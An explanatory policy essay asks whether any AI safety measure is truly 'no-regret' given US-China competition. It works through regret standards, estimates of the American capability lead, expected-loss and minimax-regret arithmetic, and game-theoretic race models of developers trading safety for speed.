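# Whether any AI safety measure is truly no-regret when a rival may be racing

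## What a no-regret safety measure is, and where the US-China contest stands

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a no-regret safety measure is a precaution that its supporters consider worth taking whatever China intends. Typical candidates are tests for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, stronger protection against theft of the model, and a duty to tell the government about serious accidents. Opponents of such rules often object that the United States may lose its lead if American companies put effort into safety and Chinese companies do not. This objection would not apply to a measure that is right in every case. Critics reply that no such measure exists, because every precaution uses resources that could have gone into a better model. The dispute is partly about facts, such as the size of the American lead, and partly about what "regret" means.

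### Regret, and two standards for "no-regret"

In decision theory, an action's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse its result is than the best result any available action would have produced in that state.

For American AI policy, the unknown is China's conduct, and three possibilities cover most of what analysts propose. China may be racing, trying to reach the most advanced AI first and accepting extra risk to do so. It may be a fast follower, copying the leader's advances soon after they appear and competing on how it uses them. Or it may be cautious, holding its own developers back for safety. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic, and a higher score is better for the United States.

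| | China racing | China a fast follower | China cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 6 (regret 0) | 8 (regret 0) | 9 (regret 0) |
| Do nothing | 5 (regret 1) | 5 (regret 3) | 5 (regret 4) |

With only these two rows, the measure is no-regret. But "do nothing" is an unrealistic alternative, because a company that skips a safety test puts the engineers and chips to work on its next model. Suppose we add that use as a third row, scoring 8 if China is racing and 6 in both other states. The best result in the racing column is now 8, so the measure has a regret of 2 there, even though the measure itself has not changed.

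"No-regret" can therefore mean two things. On a better-than-nothing standard, a measure must leave the country better off than inaction would in every state of the world. On a best-use standard, it must do at least as well in every state as the best alternative use of the same resources. A defender who shows that a test beats inaction and a critic who shows that the same engineers could sometimes do more good elsewhere may both be right, because they are applying different standards. The best-use standard is very hard to meet, since a measure fails it if another use is even slightly better in a single state.

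That is a good reason to prefer the more modest term "low-regret", for a measure whose worst-case downside is small compared with what it protects against. In the example with three actions, the measure's worst regret is 2, compared with 3 for working on the next model and 4 for doing nothing. Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, use the term this way when they recommend "low-regret policy actions" with "minimal downside if the risks prove overblown". But the unknown in their version is how dangerous it would be to automate AI research. A measure could have little downside if that danger turns out to be small, and still have a large one if a rival is close behind.

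### The climate-policy origin

The phrase "no-regret" comes from climate policy, where economists were already arguing over it in the 1990s. In its 2001 assessment, under the title *No Regrets Options*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined these as ways of cutting greenhouse gases whose direct and indirect benefits outweigh the cost of carrying them out. By convention, those benefits exclude avoided climate damage. Insulation that saves a household more on fuel than it cost would qualify, even for someone who thinks global warming is harmless. NAB, Vanuatu's advisory board on climate change, notes that no-regret options are also called "measures worth doing anyway".

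The no-regret standard is harder to meet for AI than for climate policy. A climate measure such as an insulation subsidy has to be worthwhile however bad warming turns out to be. An AI measure has to be worthwhile whatever another government does, and unlike the climate, that government can change its plans in response.

Even so, economists found hidden costs, and the IPCC conceded that most costing studies had not counted all external and implementation costs. The accounting also rested on disputed assumptions about how economies work. Bottom-up studies, which start from particular technologies, mostly assumed that the economy wastes energy, so a good policy can cut emissions and save money at once. Top-down studies assumed an efficient economy, in which any cut in emissions costs money. On that assumption no-regrets options cannot exist, whatever the evidence about a particular measure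 such as insulation. The panel concluded that a no-regrets option requires a market or institutional failure that a policy can correct for less than the correction is worth. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) added that side benefits can enlarge the no-regrets potential, but warned that estimates of those benefits vary widely.

The same condition applies to AI. If American companies already used every chip and working hour in the way that best serves the country, any safety rule would divert some of them from their best use. Anyone who claims that a measure is no-regret therefore has to explain what the companies neglect and why. One plausible explanation is that they neglect harm that falls on others. A company that loses a model to foreign spies bears only part of the damage, so it may spend too little on guarding the model.

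The panel also mentioned a stricter sense of the term, in which a no-regrets policy must not prevent even better outcomes later, for example through lock-in. It noted that the climate literature had not adopted this sense. The stricter sense is close to the best-use standard, and is in effect what critics of AI safety measures are asking for.

### What a safety measure uses up

The critics point to opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the resources a measure takes. For an AI safety measure, those resources can be money, computing power, skilled people and calendar time.

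Money is the easiest of these to count and, for the largest companies, probably the easiest to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay that defends safety rules against the race objection, includes an informal check with people at AI laboratories, who expected most of the burden of safety testing to come from "complexity, personnel, and delay".

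Computing power means the specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. A chip running a safety test cannot run an experiment at the same time, and companies with fewer chips run fewer experiments. Skilled people are even scarcer. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered as much as $1 billion to a single AI researcher. Moving such a person to safety work means giving up other work they could do, and the size of that loss depends on what one considers the best alternative. Fist and Khan argue that talent and chips withdrawn from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research could go into spreading AI through the economy, or into defences against cyberattack and disease. If those uses are worth nearly as much to the country, the country loses little by the move even where the company loses a lot.

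ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes between delaying a model's release and slowing the growth of capability. A company that holds back a finished model for testing delays its release, but capability keeps growing if the company goes on building the next model. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, slow the growth itself. Both kinds of delay appear in arguments as "a three-month delay", although they have different consequences.

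In the contest with China, any of these drawbacks is trivial unless it could change which country leads in some plausible scenario. A four-month delay might be trivial or decisive, depending on how long the lead is.

### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

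Epoch AI also reports a shorter gap of four months, which people often quote as though it measured the same thing. It compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The figure also isn't strictly a comparison of countries. Several strong open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models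 closed, and some American companies publish open ones.

Both figures probably understate the American lead. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts this effect at almost a factor of two. Leading American companies also do not always release their best systems. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, which is its author's personal estimate.

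Governments have run their own tests, chiefly on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched American models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven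 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own index of cyber skills.

On broader tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Claims that the lead has vanished rest on narrower measures. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot had "all but erased" the lead, citing tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But when the British and American institutes had the same model attack a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to CAISI, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The Next Web (2026) reported a 2.7%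 gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. That is the difference between ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on a public leaderboard. Because the zero point of such a rating is arbitrary, the percentage is of very little use to a policymaker and cannot be converted into a lead in months.

Most of the broad measures are consistent with a US lead of roughly six to nine months, while a generous test gives four. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens export controls and American companies make their models harder to copy.

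### Computing power and borrowed progress

Estimates of computing power suggest a much longer American lead than comparisons of models do. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio, while Astral Codex Ten used an older figure of ten. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

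To convert this ratio of inputs into time, IFP used the past relation between computing power and capability, and found that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that. IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, though the evidence for that number is thin. ChinaTalk adds other ways to follow closely, such as buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all.

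A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate roughly equates each doubling of computing power with a little over three months. If that relation holds for small changes, an American developer that gave up a tenth of its computing power would lose about two weeks. One that gave up half would lose more than three months, a large part of the present lead.

The US advantage in computing power depends partly on chip smuggling. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection for 2026 in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Anthropic claims that action against smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a stake in such action because Chinese developers distil its models, but its claim is consistent with IFP's projection.

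### Why analysts disagree about whether China is racing

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His case for urgency assumes that China is racing toward the same goal.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, denies that there is an AI race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he describes a Chinese programme called AI Plus, which aims to put good-enough AI into about 70% of industry within four or five years. He thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person across most mental work. Astral Codex Ten likewise describes China's plan as accepting weaker models for about ten years while it builds up its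 chip industry, and winning on robots, drones and factories in the meantime.

A fast follower and a racer that is short of chips look much the same from outside, because both trail by some months, copy what they can and get the most out of limited hardware. Anthropic attributes China's lag to chip shortages, while Graylin attributes it to a choice of priorities, and the size of the gap doesn't show which is right. China is also several actors. Graylin says the government barely noticed DeepSeek until its models became famous, so a laboratory may be racing while the state is not. If China follows today mainly because it lacks chips, it may start to race once it can make enough of its own.

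## The argument that every safety measure can be regretted, and the reply about size

As long as China might be racing, a critic of AI safety rules can name a state of the world in which a precaution turns out to have been a mistake. The full argument has five steps:

1. Every safety measure uses money, computing power, skilled people or time that could have gone into a better model.
2. In a close race, any loss of speed might decide who comes first.
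3. The country that comes second may never recover.
4. Nobody in Washington can be sure that the United States is not in such a race.
5. The country could therefore come to regret any safety measure, and none is no-regret.

Few critics set out all five steps. In public they mostly assert that the race is close or that defeat would be permanent, and leave the listener to draw the conclusion about safety measures.

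### Who makes the argument

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on voluntary government tests of powerful new models because, he said, he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in Sheehan, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). Sheehan rejects this argument because Chinese companies largely caught up under much heavier rules. David Sacks objects to an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He says in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that with such an agency "we could lose this AI race to China". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks regards the race as potentially existential.

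Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark in order to dispute it. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred adopting an imperfect strategy now to waiting for a perfect one.

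Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, applies the argument to military AI. In his 2026 strategy memorandum for the Department of War, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system pursues the goals people intend. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he has also described obstacles to fast deployment, including testing and evaluation, as "operational risks".

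The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had launched the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. The scenario makes the danger vivid, but the gap he imagines is far longer than the delay from most safety tests.

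Some of these people have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the source of the Andreessen quotation, reports that his venture capital firm funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before release. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The other side has backers too, since Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. These interests are a good reason to check the numbers, but they do not determine whether the argument is sound.

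Some supporters of safety measures accept part of this argument. A Lawfare article defending Trump's original order conceded that the order's 90-day window before release was "a real cost in a fast-moving race". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concedes less. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling safety oversight, and he considers that belief fatally flawed.

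### What the argument proves

The critics are right about nearly every measure under the best-use standard, because a measure fails that standard if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits in even one possible situation. An obvious example is a three-day test that finds nothing wrong with a model while a Chinese rival is close behind.

The critics' first step, however, shows only that a measure has some downside. Better protection of models against theft might still do more good than harm in every scenario, because it helps most when China is racing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly says it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow America relative to China or speed it up. Secure data centres keep out Chinese spies, and tags that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder. The essayist Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on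 AI safety and the race with China* that the companies already guard their models, and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress at present.

A government might also regret a measure for reasons unrelated to speed. Nonzero's *This Week's TACO*, a newsletter that on balance favours oversight, points out that early access to unreleased models would give an administration more powerful hacking tools than any on the market, which it might misuse.

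Doing nothing can also be regretted. A company that skips a three-day test will regret it if the model has a dangerous flaw that the test would have found. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace could have saved some of that time, though some of it might have been lost under any policy. Inaction could also harm people outside the company, at worst through a pandemic that someone started with AI's help.

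Inaction can also be regretted, so critics who reject safety measures because each could be regretted have to reject inaction too. A standard that rules out almost every option doesn't help much in choosing between them. To reject a particular measure, a critic must also argue that the regret from taking it would be larger or more likely than the regret from not taking it.

### The reply about size

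Alexander's main reply is that the drag from the safety rules under discussion is "too small to matter". He bases this on an estimate that they would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which Krishnan disputes because it leaves out the friction that rules cause inside a company. But the logic of the reply does not depend on that estimate. For any delay, however it arises:

expected loss = (chance that China is racing) × (chance that the delay exceeds the lead) × (stake)

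The stake is what the United States would lose by coming second. The chance that the delay exceeds the lead must be conditional on China racing, since a racing China would probably be closer behind than a cautious one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that China is racing and that, if it is, the American lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight months. In a race, a three-day delay (a tenth of a month) would have a 0.1 ÷ 8, or 1.25%, chance of exceeding the lead. Multiplying by the 30% chance of a race gives an expected loss of 0.375% of the stake.

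| Delay | Chance that it exceeds the lead | Expected loss, as a share of the stake | Accident risk needed beforehand, if the measure halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.25% | 0.375% | 0.75% |
| 1 month | 12.5% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 3 months | 37.5% | 11.25% | 22.5% |

A measure is worthwhile if the accident risk it removes, multiplied by the harm of an accident, exceeds the expected loss. If a serious accident would be exactly as bad as losing the lead, the three-day delay must cut the chance of an accident by more than 0.375 percentage points, and the three-month delay by more than 11.25 points. The last column of the table gives the same condition for a measure that halves the risk. A three-day test would be worthwhile if the chance of an accident had been above 0.75%, and a three-month delay if it had been above 22.5%.

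If an accident would be only a tenth as bad as losing the lead, the required cuts in risk are ten times as large. The short test would have to remove 3.75 percentage points, which is demanding but possible, while the long delay would have to remove 112.5, which is impossible. On these numbers, the reply about size therefore defends short tests well but long pauses poorly.

The assumed average lead of four months is fairly generous to the critics, since most of the broad measurements put it at six to nine. If the lead were certainly between six and nine months, as Sacks says it is, a three-month delay could not exceed it and the expected loss would be zero. But the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* claims that China "has nearly caught up". If the lead were between zero and two months, the expected loss would be 1.5% of the stake for the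 three-day delay and 30% for the three-month delay.

The 30% is a guess. Krishnan thinks analysts rely too heavily on the claim that China is content to follow, because its government has often redirected capital very quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. But even if China is certainly racing, with the original range of leads the expected loss rises to only 1.25% for the three-day delay, compared with 37.5% for the three-month delay.

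When Sacks says that every month counts, he may instead mean that each month of lead has a value of its own, whether or not America ever falls behind. Suppose an eight-month lead is worth the whole stake and each month is worth an eighth of it. A three-day delay would then lose America an eightieth of the stake, which is again 1.25%, if China is racing. That loss is still small, but a three-month delay would now lose part of the stake even if America had a long lead.

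A delay can also shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. Chinese companies learn from American models after release, so ChinaTalk argues that when American companies hold a model back, Chinese companies have to wait too. If a three-month American delay set Chinese developers back by half as long, the lead would shrink by six weeks and the expected loss would fall from 11.25% to about 5.6%. This argument applies best to delays in release. A limit on computing power shrinks the lead more, though ChinaTalk does not expect the United States to lose it altogether.

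### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still object that the stake is so large that even 0.375% of it is too much to lose. If a three-day test removes one percentage point of accident risk, the critic is right only if losing the lead would be more than 2.7 times as bad as the accident. If losing the lead would be more than 267 times as bad, no three-day test would be worth running, even one that prevented a certain accident.

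The comparison depends on the ratio, which a larger stake does not automatically raise. If both sides grow by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. An AI that could give China permanent control of the world would also be powerful enough to do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it. Arbel and Tokson extend the possible costs of racing to human extinction.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the extreme version of this reasoning. As a planner becomes more averse to risk, the worst scenario comes to dominate the decision, however small its probability, as long as it is above zero. The conclusion then depends entirely on which scenario the planner treats as worst. The planner would reject any delay if that were a Chinese victory, and would accept almost any delay if it were an uncontrollable American system.

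### Many small delays, and rules that only tighten

Ten separate three-day delays add up to a month and raise the expected loss to 3.75%. Alexander considers a similar objection, that his estimate might be ten times too low and that there might be ten such measures. He replies that there are bigger threats to the lead, above all a proposal to sell advanced chips to China, which by IFP's calculation would cut America's advantage in computing power to about twofold. This is a fair criticism of people who fear safety rules and favour chip sales, but it does not answer someone who opposes both.

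A better answer is that, in the example, each additional three-day delay adds the same 0.375% until the total reaches eight months. The benefit of each measure therefore has to outweigh only the harm from its own delay, regardless of how many other measures there are. Some delays also overlap, since three teams can test copies of the same model during the same three days.

But each delay adds the same amount only under the assumption that every lead is equally likely. If the lead is instead certain to be between four and eight months, the first four months of delay add nothing, and each three-day delay after that adds 0.75%. Somebody would then have to track the total delay, because a measure that is harmless when adopted first might be harmful when adopted after many others.

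The most serious objection is that rules rarely stay small. The Washington Post's editorial board, which Nonzero quotes, praised Trump for cancelling the order partly because its scope "could easily have broadened" from cybersecurity to vaguer safety concerns. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* warns that cooperation on cybersecurity could turn into industrial policy. Krishnan calls regulations "(mainly) ratchets" and cites finance after 2008, aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the FDA as examples.

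The formula can account for this. For a short test, the risk of later expansion can easily matter more than the test itself. If a three-day test has a 10% chance of growing into a three-month hold, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.375% + 0.1 × 11.25%, or about 1.5%, nearly four times the original figure. A chance of only 3.4% is enough to double the original figure.

However, a longer hold may prevent more accidents, so its extra cost is not entirely wasted. Strict rules could also arrive without a small rule leading to them. Alexander expects governments to overreact after an AI disaster as they did after 11 September, and argues that modest rules now would make this less likely. Two of Krishnan's own examples fit this account, because the heavy rules followed the financial crisis and the terrorist attacks. The calculation should therefore include only the change a small rule makes to the chance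 of a large one, and nobody has a good estimate of that. An expiry date or a legal cap on the number of days would reduce the uncertainty.

### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

Much of this depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Planners who face this problem with flood defences or power stations often use a rule called minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. They list the options and the possible states of the world, calculate the regret of each option in each state, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to choose a climate policy. In the previous section's three-action example, the worst regrets were 2, 3 and 4, so planners using the rule would choose the safety measure, whose worst regret was 2.

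A more detailed example shows how fragile that result is. Suppose losing the lead costs 100 points and a serious accident costs 60. A three-day test costs 1 point in itself and a three-month hold costs 10, and either would find a dangerous flaw. The regrets are:

| | Sound model, China far behind | Flawed model, China far behind | Sound model, China racing two months behind | Sound model, China racing one day behind |
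|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-day test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Three-month hold | 10 | 9 | 110 | 110 |

Without the last column, the worst regrets are 59, 1 and 110, so minimax regret recommends the three-day test by a wide margin. Including the column raises the test's worst regret to 101, so the rule recommends no precaution at all, whose worst regret is still 59. In the earlier example, the chance that China was racing less than three days behind was 0.375%. Minimax regret treats that possibility the same as any other, so the reply about size no longer works.

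Anderson and Zachary identify this as a general weakness of the rule. Planners don't have to choose arbitrary probabilities, but they often have to choose a very small number of scenarios just as arbitrarily. Here the decisive choice is whether to include a neck-and-neck race. If they do, the answer depends on which disaster is worse. When the loss from an accident is 150 instead of 60, the rule again selects the three-day test.

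Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. The previous section's example could include a reckless crash programme that scores 12 if China is racing and 0 otherwise. The rule would not select it, because its worst regret is 9, but including it raises the best score in the racing column from 8 to 12. The safety measure's worst regret then rises from 2 to 6, while that of working on the next model rises only from 3 to 4. The rule now ranks working on the next model above the safety measure, although neither option's scores have changed. Anderson and Zachary warn that this property lets interested parties game a decision, which would be easy for a lobbyist who could add options to the list.

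They also point out that minimising *expected* regret, with each state weighted by its probability, always leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss. A government willing to state even rough probabilities can therefore minimise expected loss and ignore regret. That seems better here because the available measurements of the lead, though imperfect, are good enough to treat a one-day gap as much less likely than a six-month one.

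### Whether the race has a finish line

The formula assumes a definite loss from coming second, but for most technologies it is hard to say what that loss would be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. Alexander thinks AI resembles the bombers in all but the most extreme scenarios, since a country two years behind would still have a usable, though worse, AI.

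Chinese planners seem to hold a similar view. Transformer cites an article by China's main economic planning agency that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sacks, too, sometimes describes victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a matter of market share, and a country can lose market share and win it back.

Arbel and Tokson add that technical knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Alexander uses the same aircraft to show that a lead need not be decisive. A lead in AI could therefore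 be worth having for a long time without ever ending the contest, which is roughly what Arbel and Tokson believe.

The important exception is recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system designs a better one and progress accelerates. If this happened fast enough, a lead of a few months might become impossible to overcome. Alexander accepts that this would be a real race, but adds that it would also be the worst time to neglect safety, because nobody could correct one version's faults before a far more powerful version replaced it. He objects to people who inconsistently treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety and as a winner-takes-all race when discussing China.

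Alexander wrote that essay before GPT-5 existed, and doubted that self-improvement would take off while computing power was scarce. The exception seems more likely now, since AI already speeds up AI research, as Parrack notes. Self-improvement might still not produce a permanent winner. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity eventually limiting progress. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leader might gain a month or two before followers overtook it.

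Parrack gives a reason to think the United States could regain a lost lead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. At that rate, an American laboratory one month behind would catch up in a little over a month. The estimate is rough, and it fails if China gets many more chips. But critics who say a lost lead cannot be regained need to explain why the advantage in computing power would not be enough.

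Krishnan's objection is that Alexander's case holds only in some futures. He names five uncertain quantities: how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how widely capability is spread among developers, how much regulation slows them, and how soon China could catch up. With four levels for each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible worlds. He had the AI model Claude assign probabilities to them and simulate the results, though he does not claim that the output is accurate. His simpler decision tree is more useful:

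| How AI develops | What else is true | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Close race, and rules slow developers | Disaster |
| Self-improvement | Close race, but rules add little delay | Does not matter |
| Self-improvement | Durable US lead, and model quality decides | Time for safety work; six months' delay may be fine |
| Self-improvement | Durable US lead, and deployment decides | May not matter |
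| Gradual progress | Models decide, and the US chip advantage holds | Practically free |
| Gradual progress | Models decide, but China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| Gradual progress | Applications decide, and rules slow deployment | Widespread legal obstruction |
| Gradual progress | Applications decide, but rules affect only models | Fine |

Krishnan concludes that Alexander's argument works in only a few parts of this tree, though by his own labels safety rules do little or no harm in five of the eight outcomes. That count doesn't settle the question, because some outcomes may be far more likely than others. Critics of safety rules have a strong argument in two cases on the tree: a close race to self-improving AI in which rules cause real delay, and a contest over applications in which rules burden the businesses that use AI. Alexander agrees that the second is a danger. His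 example is a Colorado law that would make schools, hospitals and employers assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, and he distinguishes such laws from rules that apply only to the largest developers.

Krishnan himself gives little weight to self-improvement without human involvement, and thinks that safety work can help if governments choose the rules carefully. He adds that if AI remains an ordinary technology, the loser of the race ends up in roughly Europe's position, which he considers "not that bad". Losing is permanent only if AI becomes something like a god. A critic who argues from irreversible defeat is therefore relying on the self-improvement half of the tree, where an unsafe system would also do the most harm.

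All these calculations treat China's behaviour as given. Anderson and Zachary explicitly make the same simplification by assuming that the planner's decision does not affect the scenarios. Arbel and Tokson think this assumption is wrong for AI, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in reply. If they are right, the chance that China is racing depends partly on whether the United States races.

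## Game-theory models of developers who can trade safety for speed

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, so they can drop the assumption that China's behaviour is fixed. A race model has two or more players, usually companies or governments, and each has some capability and decides how careful to be. More care makes a disaster less likely but usually slows the player down or costs money. The modeller gives each outcome a payoff and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

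In these models, one-sided safety spending means that one player takes extra caution while its rival acts in its own best interest. The cautious player regrets the spending if it would have done better with less caution, given how the rival reacts.

### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

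A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, is how much a team minds a rival's success. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average. Alternatively, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader's limit is therefore:

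highest safety at which the leader still wins = lead ÷ enmity (or full safety, if the result is above 1)

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the leader insists on full safety, the follower overtakes it, because overtaking gives the follower a payoff of about 0.6 and accepting defeat gives it 0.5. The chance of disaster then doubles to about 40%, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.3. The leader would regret going above a safety level of 0.8, but it would also regret stopping at 0.5, because it could have gone up to 0.8 and still won. At an enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.4 or below, the leader can choose full safety and still win.

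This limit depends on the follower acting in its own interest. In the example, a follower that took no precautions, whatever the danger to itself, would beat any leader whose safety was above 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues do not measure leads in months, but going from no precautions to full ones lowers a team's score by one unit, so Δ is the lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If the lead is six months and full precautions take three, Δ is 2 and the leader can take all of them even at an enmity of 1. If they take twelve months, Δ is 0.5, and at that enmity the leader can take only half. The reply about size therefore holds even when every team will cut corners as soon as doing so is to its advantage.

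### Enmity, the number of teams, and what rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), with the same maximum. If everyone knows everything, the lead decides, as above. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

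| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, doubling µ to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

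Oddly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A leader that can see a rival close behind has little room for caution, while a team that doesn't know its position has to plan for an average race. Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing measurements of the American lead.

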